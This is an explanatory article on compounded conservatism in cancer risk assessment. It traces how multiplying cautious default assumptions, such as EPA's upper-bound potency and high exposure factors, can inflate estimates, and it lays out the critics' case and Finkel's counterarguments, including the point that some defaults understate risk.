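# Compounding conservatism: what happens to a risk estimate when cautious assumptions are multiplied

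## How a risk estimate is built from default assumptions

Compounded conservatism is the extra caution in a risk estimate that comes from multiplying several inputs that the assessor deliberately set high. It arises mainly in the regulation of toxic chemicals. An agency such as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must estimate the cancer risk from a polluted well or an old waste site, and it rarely knows all the quantities it needs. Where specific data are missing, the assessor uses a default assumption, which is a standard value or model. Many defaults are conservative, meaning they are chosen to make the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. A conservative input is usually an upper bound, a value that the true quantity is unlikely to exceed.

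### A contaminated well

Suppose an industrial solvent has leaked into a household well. It has caused tumours in laboratory animals, and nobody has studied its effects in people. The added lifetime cancer risk for someone who drinks the water is a chain of multiplications and divisions:

risk = (concentration × daily intake × days per year × years) ÷ (body weight × days in a lifetime) × cancer potency

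The terms before the last give an average daily dose, in milligrams of solvent per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by a 70-year lifetime follows a default in EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1986), under which a high dose over a short period counts the same as a low dose spread over a lifetime. The last term, cancer potency, is the estimated added lifetime cancer risk per unit of daily dose.

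| Quantity | Typical value | Cautious value | Cautious ÷ typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent in the water (mg per litre) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Water drunk (litres per day) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Days per year at home | 350 | 350 | 1 |
| Years in the home | 9 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Body weight (kg) | 70 | 70 | 1 |
| Average daily dose (mg per kg) | 0.000035 | 0.00059 | 17 |
| Cancer potency (risk per mg per kg per day) | 0.01 | 0.029 | 2.9 |
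| **Added lifetime cancer risk** | **3.5 in 10 million** | **1.7 in 100,000** | **48** |

The solvent is hypothetical. Its cautious exposure values are those for benzene in *Class Exercise # 1*, a worked problem from a UT Austin course. Its cautious potency is numerically equal to the benzene figure in UT Austin's *Class Exercise # 6*, but for the solvent it represents an upper bound from animal tests. The typical value of nine years is a national median for time spent in one home. The typical concentration, water intake and potency are illustrative, as is treating 0.05 mg per litre as a high reading.

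Each cautious value is between 2 and 3.3 times the typical value, but the final risk estimate is about 48 times as high because the ratios multiply (2.5 × 2 × 3.3 × 2.9).

The cautious column mixes high-end values with averages. The 30 years is a 90th percentile, a figure that nine people in ten do not exceed, but the body weight is an average. EPA kept this mixture when it revised its defaults for Superfund, the federal programme that cleans up hazardous waste sites. Stalcup (2014), in *Human Health Evaluation Manual, Supplemental Guidance*, raised adult water intake from 2 to 2.5 litres a day (a 90th percentile), cut the time in one home from 30 years to 26 (also a 90th percentile) and raised body weight from 70 to 80 kg (a mean). For the well, the three changes almost cancel, lowering the cautious risk from 1.7 to 1.6 in 100,000. According to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About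 Update of Standard Default Exposure Factors* (2015), the agency kept the 90th percentile for residence because the older default had also been a 90th percentile. RAIS's *Chemical Risk Guide*, a guide to such calculations from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, calls conditions of this kind "reasonable maximum exposure".

### Why assessors need defaults

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) concluded that the basic problem in risk assessment is incomplete data, and that reorganising the agencies would not solve it. Nobody can monitor all the air people breathe and the water they drink, and few chemicals have caused enough measurable human cancers to calculate their potency. The report recommended uniform guidelines, and defined a default as the option that seems, as a matter of policy, "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary".

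A second committee took up the same question in 1994, in the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*. It worried mainly that without standing defaults, an assessor could manipulate the process by picking a model for each chemical according to whether regulating that chemical looked politically feasible. Defaults also let companies predict what an agency will do, and they assign the burden of persuasion, so a manufacturer who thinks the standard model is wrong for its product has to produce the evidence. The agency may still depart from a default when it judges the evidence good enough.

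### The upper bound in EPA's 1986 guidelines

For a chemical with only animal data, like the solvent in the well, the potency figure depends on the most consequential of these defaults, the choice of curve for estimating risk at low doses. No experiment can measure cancer risk at the doses people get from a well, so laboratories give rats or mice doses high enough to produce tumours in a modest number of animals, and the assessor extends a curve from those doses down to the human one. Several curves may fit the animal data about equally well but give very different risks at low doses, so, as EPA acknowledged, goodness of fit cannot determine which one to use.

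EPA's default was the linearized multistage procedure. It fits the tumour counts with a curve of the form

P(d) = 1 − exp[−(q₀ + q₁d + q₂d² + …)]

where P is the probability of a tumour and d is the dose. At low doses the squared and higher terms become negligible and the added risk is roughly q₁ × d, a straight line: cut the dose a thousandfold and the estimated risk falls a thousandfold. The assessor then sets aside the best-fitting value of q₁ and uses the largest value that the data allow at 95% confidence. That larger slope becomes the cancer potency.

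EPA called the result a "plausible upper limit to the risk", now more commonly phrased as a "plausible upper bound". The agency warned that such an estimate is not necessarily a realistic prediction and that the true risk "may be as low as zero". It told assessors to state the risk as a range from zero to the upper limit. It gave no best estimate within that range because no established procedure existed for making one, but it committed to providing best estimates if data and procedures became available. The 95% accounts only for chance in the animal experiment, given the chosen curve. It leaves out the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape or that people respond differently from mice, so it can't be read as a 95% probability that the true human risk is below the limit.

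Other defaults also affect the estimate. Without evidence to the contrary, EPA gave most weight to the animal study showing the greatest sensitivity, because people might be as sensitive as the most sensitive species. It generally counted benign tumours together with malignant ones. It also scaled doses between species by body surface area instead of weight. Small animals have more surface area per kilogram, so for a 30-gram mouse and a 70-kilogram person, this makes the estimated human potency about 13 times higher than scaling by weight would.

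The guidelines allowed only one significant figure in a risk estimate, so the well's 1.7 in 100,000 becomes 2 in 100,000. EPA also wanted a letter code beside every risk figure to show the strength of the evidence. On 29 March 2005, EPA issued the final guidelines that replaced these.

### Estimating a risk and deciding what to do

Risk assessment means estimating how large a risk is, and risk management means deciding what to do about it. EPA divided assessment into as many as four steps: determining whether a substance can cause cancer, estimating how the response changes with dose, estimating how much exposure people get, and combining the results. Assessors were to do this without considering the consequences of regulation. Managers would then consider the law, costs, technical limits and politics.

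The well calculation can also be run backwards. The exercise that supplies the potency starts from an acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 and solves for the concentration that would produce it. With the cautious inputs, that limit is 0.029 mg per litre, and a well at 0.05 mg per litre exceeds it. With the typical inputs from the table, the limit is about 0.57 mg per litre, and the same well is far below it. Choosing the acceptable risk is part of risk management, but here the assessment choices of two litres a day and a potency of 0.029 determine whether somebody has to clean up the well.

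The 1994 National Academies committee debated whether EPA, in choosing default assumptions, should favour credible models that guard against underestimating a risk or aim for the estimate most likely to be true. It reached no consensus and concluded that the choice ultimately rests on policy judgements.

### Median, mean and upper percentiles

"The estimate most likely to be true" can mean several different numbers. A quantity that is uncertain, or that varies from person to person, has a distribution of possible values. The median, or 50th percentile, has half the probability on each side. The mean is the arithmetic average. The 95th percentile has 95% of the probability at or below it.

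The median and mean of a symmetrical bell curve are equal. Most quantities in a risk estimate are not distributed symmetrically, because they cannot fall below zero and may be very large. If a potency is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10, its median is 1 but its mean is 3.7. The high and low values each differ from the median by a factor of ten, but the high value is 9 above it and the low value is only 0.9 below, which raises the mean.

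The usual model for such quantities is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Its spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, and its mean is

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

The mean of a lognormal distribution is exp(σ²/2) times its median, so the mean exceeds the median whenever there is any spread, and the gap grows quickly as σ rises. At σ = 1, the mean is 1.6 times the median and the 95th percentile is 5.2 times the median. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (Finkel, 1994) works through a much more uncertain example, with a standard error of a factor of 10 in either direction (σ = 2.3). The mean is then 14 times the median, not far below the 90th percentile, which is 19 times the median.

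Finkel's everyday example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Even in a state with some high-radon areas, a randomly chosen home is unlikely to have more than 10 picocuries per litre. The state's average may still be 10 or more, because a small number of homes have far higher levels.

### Uncertainty and variability

The radon levels differ from house to house, and would still differ if every house were measured perfectly. This is variability, a real difference between people, places or times. Uncertainty is lack of knowledge about a true value, and better research can reduce it. The table for the well contains both. The amount people drink and the time they stay in their homes vary from person to person, while the solvent's potency at very low doses is uncertain because nobody has measured it directly. The 1994 committee divided uncertainty into parameter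 uncertainty, about the right number to put into a model, and model uncertainty, about which model is right (for example, whether a carcinogen has a dose below which it does no harm). Model uncertainty is often harder to quantify.

Variability between people can be large. In EPA's *Ingestion of Water and Other Select Liquids* (2015), babies under one month old have an average intake of 52 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per day. The cautious adult in the well example drinks 29 millilitres per kilogram per day.

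Finkel argues that a high default chosen because of uncertainty expresses a preference for being "better safe than sorry". A high default for a quantity that varies between people instead determines whom the regulator will protect. Assuming thirty years in one house overstates exposure for most residents, but it is accurate for a person who stays thirty years, and lowering the figure would withdraw protection from that person. The well calculation multiplies both kinds of caution together, so it gives an upper estimate for a resident who stays a long time and drinks a lot of water, assuming the solvent is as potent as the data plausibly allow.

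### Level and amount of conservatism

People who call an estimate "too conservative" may be objecting to either its level or its amount of conservatism, terms that Finkel coined. The level is the probability that the estimate is not too low, so a 99th-percentile estimate has a higher level than a 95th-percentile one. The amount is how far the estimate lies above a central value.

His example is the speed of light, for which scientists might report a best estimate of 186,300 miles per second and a 99th-percentile upper limit of 186,301. The level of conservatism is very high, but the amount is only one mile per second. If a quantity is instead uncertain by a factor of 10, even the 75th percentile, a modest level, is nearly five times the median. An agency can therefore keep the same level for decades while the amount shrinks, as long as research keeps narrowing the uncertainty.

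Finkel measured the amount of conservatism as a difference. A ratio is more convenient for quantities that are uncertain by a multiplicative factor, and in the well example the cautious result is 48 times the typical one. The level of conservatism is harder to find because it depends on how often all the inputs would be high at once.

The distinction also separates two similar complaints. One critic may think the 95th percentile is too cautious, which is a disagreement about values. Another may accept the 95th percentile but object that the assessor aimed for it and reached the 99.9th instead, which can happen unnoticed when conservative assumptions compound. With a factor of 10 in uncertainty, that error would raise the estimate from 44 times the median to more than 1,200 times.

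### The dispute

Critics say that multiplying cautious values produces estimates far above any plausible risk. Defenders reply that the effect is exaggerated, that some standard assumptions are not cautious, and that assessments leave out important hazards. GAO's *Risk Assessment Process and Issues* (1993), a review of Superfund by Congress's audit office, reported that many interested parties believed standardised assumptions overstated the risks at waste sites, while EPA believed the law required a conservative approach. The argument continues, and a US executive order of May 2025, as quoted in Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science*, directs agencies to rely on "overly precautionary assumptions" only when the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action.

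## The case that layered caution yields implausible estimates

Two months after EPA issued its 1986 guidelines, the Harvard policy scholars Nichols and Zeckhauser attacked the approach behind them in *The Perils of Prudence*. They accepted that each of EPA's cautious assumptions might look reasonable by itself, but argued that multiplying a long series of them gives a number too high to be the "plausible upper bound" EPA promised.

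### From emissions to cancer risk

Nichols and Zeckhauser followed an EPA cancer assessment through three steps: estimating how much of a substance enters the environment, how much of it reaches people, and how much cancer each unit of exposure causes. They quantified some of the cautious choices in these steps.

| Cautious choice | How much it raises the estimate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Early figures for benzene emissions from one type of chemical plant | About 5 times | EPA's own final figures |
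| Pittsburgh weather applied to all those plants | More than 1.5 times | An industry calculation using local weather |
| Linear "one-hit" dose-response model | Often hundreds or thousands of times | Other models fitted to the same data |
| Highest slope allowed at 95% confidence | Usually 2 or 3 times, occasionally several orders of magnitude | The best-fitting slope |
| Scaling animal doses by surface area | About 13 times (mouse) or 6 times (rat) | Scaling by body weight |

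Multiplying these rows together would be a mistake, and Nichols and Zeckhauser did not do it. The rows don't all apply to the same estimate. EPA's benzene potency, for example, came from studies of workers, so it involved no scaling from mice. The comparisons also differ in quality. The emissions overestimate is well established, because EPA itself replaced its early figures with lower ones, though by then the early figures had already led it to make these plants a high priority. The weather figure comes from the industry that EPA was regulating. The dose-response figures compare one assumption with another, and nobody knew which was closer to the truth.

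There is no overall figure for how much EPA's other cautious assumptions raised its risk estimates. The agency often assumed that plants ran at full capacity, though few do. It assumed that new dyes would stay in use for 40 years, when the average dye lasts less than a third as long. Its dispersion models predicted outdoor concentrations, so its estimates implicitly assumed that people were outdoors all day. For "maximum individual risk", it assumed that a person spends their whole life at the point of highest pollution, never leaving even for work or school. Most estimates for contaminated groundwater ignored the possibility that people would discover the contamination and switch to another source.

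Nichols and Zeckhauser considered dose-response by far the most troublesome step. The one-hit model assumes that a single molecule can start a cancer, which makes risk proportional to dose when doses are low. If 10% of rats develop tumours at some dose and people receive a thousandth of it, the one-hit model predicts a human risk of about 1 in 10,000. A model in which risk rises with the square of the dose can fit the same rat result but predicts a human risk of 1 in 10 million, which is 1,000 times lower.

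EPA's multistage procedure can produce either a straight line or a curve at low doses, but using the 95% limit forces a straight line even when a curve fits the data better. If the best fit already has a straight-line component, the limit only makes it steeper. Otherwise the limit adds one, and the gap between the two estimates widens as the dose falls, which is how the increase can reach several orders of magnitude. Nichols and Zeckhauser conceded that slight changes in the data can move the best fit a long way, and that it can even have a negative slope.

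The surface-area factor is the cube root of the ratio of body weights, because surface area rises with roughly the two-thirds power of weight. Studies of chemicals tested in several species gave little reason to prefer either method, and EPA chose the one that gave the higher result.

Nichols and Zeckhauser gave no factor for the effect of counting benign tumours or of using the most sensitive strain of animal. They compared counting benign tumours to performing an autopsy on everyone who dies and blaming cancer whenever a tumour is found. EPA's reason for using the most sensitive strain was that some people are more sensitive than others. Nichols and Zeckhauser replied that many people are average or less sensitive than average, and an estimate for the whole population should include them. The bias also grows as a laboratory tests more strains, because the most alarming result is likely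 to be higher even if the chemical is no more dangerous.

Smaller decisions can also matter. Two EPA analysts concluded that the agency's potency estimate was four times too high, because they thought their colleagues had underestimated how much benzene the workers in the studies had breathed and had counted some deaths that should have been excluded. A physician retained by industry, who disputed the background risk for one group of workers, concluded that the estimate was ten times too high. All of them used the same basic model and data.

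### Two illustrations of compounding

Nichols and Zeckhauser imagined a risk that is the product of five independent factors. The expected value (mean) of such a product is the product of the factors' expected values, so if the assessor sets every factor at twice its expected value, the estimate is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times the expected risk. With ten factors it would be 1,024 times. The doubling is hypothetical, and the example does not show how many inputs in a real assessment are that far above their means.

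Their other example is a real chemical, the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene. Decision analysts had estimated its cancer risk using only two alternatives for each of three choices. The lowest estimate used rats, a nonlinear curve and scaling by weight. The highest used mice, a linear curve and scaling by surface area, and was 35,000 times as large, an average factor of about 33 per choice. EPA's standard procedure takes the more cautious option each time, so it produces the highest estimate.

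The 35,000 measures how widely the estimates differ. It doesn't show that the highest one exceeds the true risk by anywhere near that much, and Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledged that nobody could determine which set of assumptions was best.

### The White House budget office's objections

In 1990 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' proposed rules, objected that worst-case assumptions gave estimates that "may overstate likely risks by several orders of magnitude". It wanted accountable officials to choose the margin of safety, and it argued that being more cautious about some risks than others distorted the government's priorities.

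*Summary of Workshop to Review an OMB Report on Regulatory Risk Assessment* (Evans, Graham and colleagues, 1992) quotes these objections and describes a review by 15 invited experts and 35 other participants. The discussion supported OMB's claims that agencies were not communicating the uncertainty in their cancer estimates and that their uniform procedures concealed margins of safety that varied from chemical to chemical. But OMB had picked examples to suit its argument instead of sampling assessments at random, and it had published without peer review. It had also ignored reasons why cancer risks might be underestimated, such as the many widely used compounds that nobody had tested adequately. The workshop therefore left open how large the margins of safety usually were.

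Richard Belzer, an economist at OMB, developed the case in *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991), which described a "cascade of biases" and used drinking water as an example. Assessors assumed that an adult drinks two litres of tap water a day, but the average adult drank 1.4 litres of all beverages, less than half of it water. They also assumed that all of the tap water came from one contaminated source, though the average adult spends more than half of waking hours away from home, and that exposure lasted 70 years, though people stay in one home for nine years on average. Each assumption may be true of a few people, but hardly anybody fits all three. Belzer estimated that together they overstate average exposure by a factor of more than fifty.

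Much of that factor comes from the 70 years. With the 30 years used for the contaminated well, the factor would be a little over twenty.

A pesticide review is stronger evidence because EPA made the comparison itself. Agencies that lacked residue data commonly assumed that farmers had treated the entire crop and that all of it carried the maximum legal residue. When EPA replaced its exposure assumptions for this pesticide with real-world data, its upper-bound cancer risk fell by a factor of 100. EPA acknowledged that even the lower figure was probably too high. This is a single case selected by a critic, but it shows that exposure assumptions alone can inflate an estimate a hundredfold.

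Belzer added up the groundwater risks EPA had published for each contaminant in wood-preserving waste and got a lifetime cancer risk of 42, or a fatal cancer about every two years for 70 years. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the low-dose approximation, potency times dose, was probably used at doses too high for it to hold. The full dose-response curve levels off at 1, so using it would give a valid probability, but the estimate would still imply that anyone exposed to the diluted waste was almost certain to get cancer.

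Belzer also repeated the perchloroethylene figure but wrongly presented 35,000 as the ratio of the upper bound to the expected value. An expected value weights each estimate by its probability, so if the eight possible combinations of assumptions were equally likely, it would be at least an eighth of the highest estimate. A ratio of 35,000 would require the highest estimate to have a probability of no more than 1 in 35,000, which nobody had shown.

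### Value judgments inside the science

The critics also objected on political grounds, arguing that officials who answer to the public should decide how much protection to provide. When the evidence doesn't show which model to use, a technical assessor has to pick one, and picking the most cautious is in effect a decision about protection. Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that EPA's leaders usually heard only the upper bound, and rarely the range of plausible estimates or the most likely one.

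Belzer's example is cadmium, a toxic metal for which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, proposed a new exposure limit. OSHA tried five dose-response models, none of which had a better biological basis than the others. At exposures near the proposed limit, two models gave a lifetime cancer risk of around 1 in 1,000, which policymakers often regard as unacceptable, and two gave practically no risk. The choice of model therefore largely determined whether OSHA found anything to regulate. Its staff used a multistage model both to decide whether the risk was significant and to calculate the benefits of regulating it.

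Belzer wanted assessors to report the full distribution of possible risks, so that an official who wanted a margin of safety could add one openly. This would make the judgments visible, but people would still have to make them. Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that for steps such as extrapolating from high doses to low ones, there was no objective way to assign probabilities to the possible answers, and that assessors would have to ask experts for subjective ones.

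### The premises of the argument

The critics' case rests on four premises:

1. A risk estimate is the product of several quantities.
2. The assessor sets each of those quantities high.
3. Nothing else in the assessment lowers the result by a comparable amount.
4. The people who use the estimate do not know how far above a central value it lies.

Hardly anyone disputes that assessors multiply inputs to estimate risk, although they also add up risks from different chemicals and routes of exposure. The claim that every input is high is more doubtful. In the well calculation, body weight is an average and the number of days at home is the same in both columns. Analysts later used simulations of Superfund sites to investigate how much caution the remaining inputs add.

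The sharpest disagreement is over whether anything offsets the caution. Finkel replied that assessments commonly leave out whole routes of exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower. Belzer answered that this defence had been fair for many years, when methods for some routes were primitive, but that assessors had since added inhalation, skin contact, meat, milk, home-grown vegetables and locally caught fish. Belzer said they had extended the same cautious assumptions to each new route, producing a "mega-worst case". This answer is sound for routes of exposure, but it doesn't cover untested chemicals, which have no risk estimate at all.

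Nichols and Zeckhauser granted that most policymakers understood EPA's figures to be upper limits, but argued that far fewer realised how many separate upward adjustments went into them or how large the combined effect was. In Finkel's terms, officials knew that the estimate was conservative but not how conservative it was.

### The same complaint in nuclear safety

British nuclear operators also thought that many of their safety cases, the documented arguments that a nuclear facility is safe, had become too conservative. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) is an industry guide to writing safety cases. One part of a safety case, design basis analysis, requires conservative assumptions about the accidents that a facility must be able to withstand.

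The guide's basic example is a release of radioactive material into the air. The dose to a worker depends on how much material is present, what fraction escapes, and what fraction of that gets past the filters and other barriers. If the analyst sets each of these ten times higher than the best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times too high. The guide warns that this can happen "without the knowledge of the analyst".

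At one site, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, so the operator installed an interlock to keep the door shut whenever fuel was there. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened. The interlock worked, but the radiation was too weak to trip it or to be a real concern. Another operator routinely calculated both a worst case and a best estimate, which differed by a factor of about 200 for internal doses. A review then found that the best estimate already contained many cautious assumptions and was conservative enough by itself.

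A single input can account for much of such a gap. In one set of 10,000 waste consignments, the mean radioactivity was 0.3 gigabecquerels, the 90th percentile was 2.0, the 99th was 3.4, and the highest was 29. Using the 90th percentile instead of the mean raises the input about sevenfold, and using the highest value raises it nearly a hundredfold.

Safety Case Forum members argued that excess caution can make a site more dangerous. Workers who maintain the extra safety equipment receive real radiation doses to prevent an accident that the analysis has exaggerated. A complicated safety case can also delay decommissioning and leave the hazard in place for longer. Their advice, adapted from a 2014 bulletin by the US National Nuclear Security Administration, is typically to set two inputs near the 95th percentile and leave the rest at their means.

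They also warned about overly optimistic assumptions. One safety case author knew of two fires in a facility within ten years, argued that new precautions would prevent any more, and assumed a frequency of one fire in 10,000 years. The facility's record suggests one every five years, 2,000 times as often. If the precautions made little difference, that one optimistic input would more than cancel three other inputs each set ten times too high.

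## The case that the charge is overstated

Much of the reply to the critics comes from Finkel's *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989). Finkel did not defend every estimate. He agreed that some strained belief, such as one for a waste incinerator in which a child seemed to live mainly on the fallout. He objected to the general conclusion that risk assessment exaggerates, and made nine points against it:

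1. No estimate gives the "actual" risk.
2. Conservative methods are no more biased than the alternatives.
3. Only some conservative assumptions are gratuitous.
4. Some standard assumptions are not conservative.
5. A chain of truly conservative steps may still give a reasonable estimate.
6. Caution at one stage may make up for leaving out another stage.
7. More science does not always mean a lower risk estimate or less uncertainty.
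8. Estimates of what regulation costs can also be biased, or the costs can be trivial.
9. Pooling comparable data is different from averaging theories that contradict each other.

The fifth point depends on how percentiles combine, which some critics had calculated wrongly. The fourth and sixth points contain three claims that are easy to confuse: that some defaults are too low, that assessments leave out some hazards, and that caution in one step may offset an omission in another. A single counterexample can show that a default is sometimes too low, but showing that errors cancel requires knowing how large they are.

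### Defaults that can be too low

A straight line drawn from a high dose back to zero can underestimate the risk at low doses, although most people on both sides regarded it as the most cautious plausible model. Some dose-response curves rise steeply at first and then level off, and the line runs below such a curve.

Bailar, Crouch and colleagues (1988), in *One-Hit Models of Carcinogenesis*, checked the one-hit formula, which is close to a straight line at low doses, against 1,212 animal tests of 308 chemicals. For each of 8,432 combinations of chemical, species, sex and cancer site, they fitted the formula to the unexposed animals and the highest-dose group, then compared its prediction with the tumours in the middle-dose group. Underestimates and overestimates were both more common than chance would explain, so the formula is not reliably conservative at the doses laboratories use. Human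 exposures are usually far lower, and Bailar and colleagues could not tell whether the underestimates continue there, though they gave six biological reasons to expect some.

Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, has a curve of this shape. Enzymes turn it into the substance that causes cancer. At high doses the enzymes can't keep up, so more gas produces few additional tumours. Finkel reported that a line fitted to unexposed animals and to groups breathing 2,500 and 6,000 parts per million gave a potency nine times lower than a line fitted to eight groups between 0 and 200 parts per million.

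EPA's potency estimate for swallowed vinyl chloride rose about a hundredfold as better data arrived, from 0.017 in 1980 to 0.14 in 1984 and 1.9 in 1985 (risk per mg per kg per day). Clewell, Gentry and colleagues (2001) recount this history in *Comparison of Cancer Risk Estimates for Vinyl Chloride*, but their own results support the critics. They based risk on the modelled amount of the gas that rodents and people metabolize. Their animal-based estimates for inhaled vinyl chloride agreed with estimates from exposed workers and were 80 times lower than the figures regulators were using. Kielhorn (2000) also found that animal studies seem to overestimate the risk, judging by reported cases of angiosarcoma, the rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride causes.

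These findings are compatible. A line drawn only from the highest doses underestimated the potency in rats, while the official estimate, which used better data, still appears to have overestimated it in people. Sass, Castleman and Wallinga (2005) argue in *Vinyl Chloride* that EPA's 2000 revision, drafted with substantial input from the chemical industry, weakened safeguards.

Researchers disagree about other substances too. Lanphear (2017) describes harm from very low exposures to lead, pesticides and flame retardants, especially during early brain development, and has found curves that are steepest at the lowest exposures. Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, hold that even a straight line at low doses is unusual for effects other than cancer. Calabrese (2022), in *Linear non-threshold (LNT) fails numerous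 toxicological stress tests*, criticises the straight line for cancer as well. Some experiments have found fewer tumours in animals given a low dose than in untreated ones. A straight line can therefore overstate or understate the risk at low doses, and researchers often cannot tell which from high-dose data alone.

Calabrese, a critic of the straight line, has also published evidence that some testing practices understate risk. Calabrese and Blain (1998), in *A Single Exposure to Many Carcinogens Can Cause Cancer*, collected about 5,000 studies and found nearly 400 chemicals that had caused tumours in animals after one dose. Some of these doses were as low as 1/125 of the dose that kills half the animals. EPA's default treats a brief high dose as though it were spread over a lifetime. This may understate the risk, because in some radiation experiments a dose given all at once caused more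 cancer than the same dose given in parts. However, 42% of the collection's positive studies reported no control group, and a dose far below the lethal one may still be well above what people encounter.

Finkel's other examples include the models that predict how pollution spreads through the air. Their designers assumed terrain without hills, valleys or buildings. In real terrain, the models predict too much pollution in some places and too little in others, particularly near the source, where concentrations are highest. They also miss the short peaks that occur when still air suddenly becomes turbulent.

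Emission estimates can also be too high or too low. At a copper smelter in Tacoma, EPA cut its estimate of arsenic from the main stacks about fourfold, but found that it had underestimated leaks from valves and other equipment by about a factor of two. The leaks were closer to the ground, where people breathe, so the two corrections roughly balanced. This example contradicts the claim that better data always lower an exposure estimate, but it doesn't rebut the critics' cases in which EPA assumed full-capacity operation or used the wrong city's weather.

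Assessors usually add the risks from different substances, which understates the total when the substances make each other worse. Among asbestos workers who smoked, the cancer rate was more than three times what adding the two separate risks would predict. This is only one pair of substances, and nobody has tested most other pairs. However, EPA has acknowledged that adding conservative estimates for a mixture overstates the total by a factor of 2 to 5, according to the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009).

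### The most sensitive animal and the upper limit

Nichols and Zeckhauser objected that choosing the most sensitive animal inflates the estimate more as laboratories test more strains. Finkel replied that EPA usually had only four groups to choose from, male and female rats and mice, and that the most sensitive of these may still be less sensitive than a person.

Finkel conceded that the choice can also go badly wrong. Some substances cause kidney tumours in male rats by a process that requires a protein called alpha-2u-globulin, which may be unique to male rats. If an assessor discards every other result and calculates potency from those tumours, the estimate may be positive when the true human risk is zero. Finkel thought unleaded petrol might be such a case. Assessors can depart from the default under guidance EPA issued on these tumours in 1991, but only because researchers had worked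 out the mechanism.

Finkel defended the 95% upper limit on the slope as prudent rather than lazy. If two of fifty animals develop tumours, the best estimate of each animal's risk is 4%. Even if that is exactly right, about one repeat experiment in twenty would produce five or more tumours, implying a risk of at least 10%. He also compared two hypothetical laboratories whose results differed by a single tumour. The best-fitting curves put the risk at a low dose at about 1 in 1.7 million for one laboratory and 1 in 10,000 for the other, a 174-fold difference, while the upper limits differed by only 25%. This is a good argument that the limit is stable, though a stable estimate can still be too high.

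Some officials denied using upper limits. Hugh Conway, director of regulatory analysis at OSHA, the workplace regulator, wrote in a 1987 letter that the agency relied on the best studies and "best estimates of risk". Conway added that asking experts for subjective probabilities, as Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted, might raise an estimate instead of lowering it. The letter appears with replies in the Cato Institute's *Risk Assessment at OSHA*.

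Nichols and Zeckhauser agreed that an expected value is often higher than a "best estimate", and said they wanted accurate estimates, not low ones. They praised OSHA for reporting the best-fitting figure beside the upper limit, but pointed out that it still assumed a straight-line relationship between dose and risk at low doses, and that a study commissioned by the Secretary of Labor had found its estimates for one major rule about ten times too high. John Morrall of the White House budget office noticed that Conway's letter defended using positive studies and setting aside negative ones, as OSHA had done with formaldehyde. The exchange shows that agencies reported risk differently, but it doesn't establish that OSHA's estimates were free of upward bias, because a best-fitting slope can still depend on a cautious choice of data and model.

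### Hazards left out

Some risk assessments have left out important routes of exposure. A person whose tap water contains a volatile chemical may take in more of it by breathing in the shower than by drinking, and contaminated vegetables and milk may expose people to more dioxin than contaminated air does. Finkel also noted that assessors often assume the population near a waste site will stay the same for seventy years, although a town may later grow around a rural site. Belzer answered that assessors had since added many of the missing routes, which greatly weakens the argument about omitted routes.

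It does not cover several assumptions that EPA makes without stating them, which the National Research Council committee, whose members included Finkel, called "missing defaults". If a chemical lacks adequate cancer studies, EPA generally treats it as posing no cancer risk worth regulating. EPA does not calculate the cancer risk from exposure before birth. Standard rodent tests expose only adult animals and end before late old age, but EPA takes the results to represent a lifetime of exposure.

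The gap that Finkel thought might matter most is the assumption that everyone exposed to the same dose of a carcinogen has the same risk. People differ in how quickly their bodies activate or break down a chemical, how well they repair DNA, and what other illnesses they have. From data on lung and colorectal cancer, he suggested a lognormal distribution in which 5% of people are at least 25 times as susceptible as the median person and 5% are at most one twenty-fifth as susceptible. The spread is therefore

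σ = ln(25) ÷ 1.645 = 1.96

and the mean is exp(1.96²/2), or 6.8, times the median. This distribution includes the less sensitive people whom Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted counted, but they can't balance the others. A very resistant person can lose no more than the whole of the median risk, while a very susceptible one can have 25 or 100 times as much.

The effect on an assessment also depends on how sensitive the test animals are compared with people, which Finkel said nobody knew. The table gives the true risk divided by the assessed risk. These ratios are calculated from Finkel's distribution and assume that the assessed risk is exactly right for a person as sensitive as the animals.

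| Sensitivity of the test animals | Population average | Person at the 97.5th percentile | Person at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater than 95% of people | 0.27 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Equal to the median person | 6.8 | 46 | 95 |
| Less than 95% of people | 170 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

In the top row, the assessment overstates the average risk nearly fourfold but still understates the risk to the most susceptible people. In the middle row, it understates the average risk almost sevenfold.

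Twenty years later, the National Research Council recommended the same 25-fold ratio between the 95th percentile and the median as a default for carcinogens whose risk is linear at low doses. If the median person's risk is 1 in a million and a million people are exposed, variation of that size raises the expected number of cancers from 1 to 6.8. The committee thought any ratio from 10 to 50 was reasonable. Part of its evidence was a simulation of 500 people exposed to 4-aminobiphenyl, a cause of bladder cancer found in cigarette smoke. The amount that bound to bladder DNA was 16 times as high at the upper 95% limit as at the geometric mean, before allowing for differences in how people's cells respond to the damage.

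Critics can fairly answer that the factor of 6.8 assumes the existing potency is right for the median person. A potency calculated from human cancer cases already averages over the people studied, so multiplying it by 6.8 would count their differences twice. Finkel replied that such studies usually follow small groups of workers, who may be healthier and more alike than the general population. This justifies some adjustment, but not necessarily one as large as 6.8.

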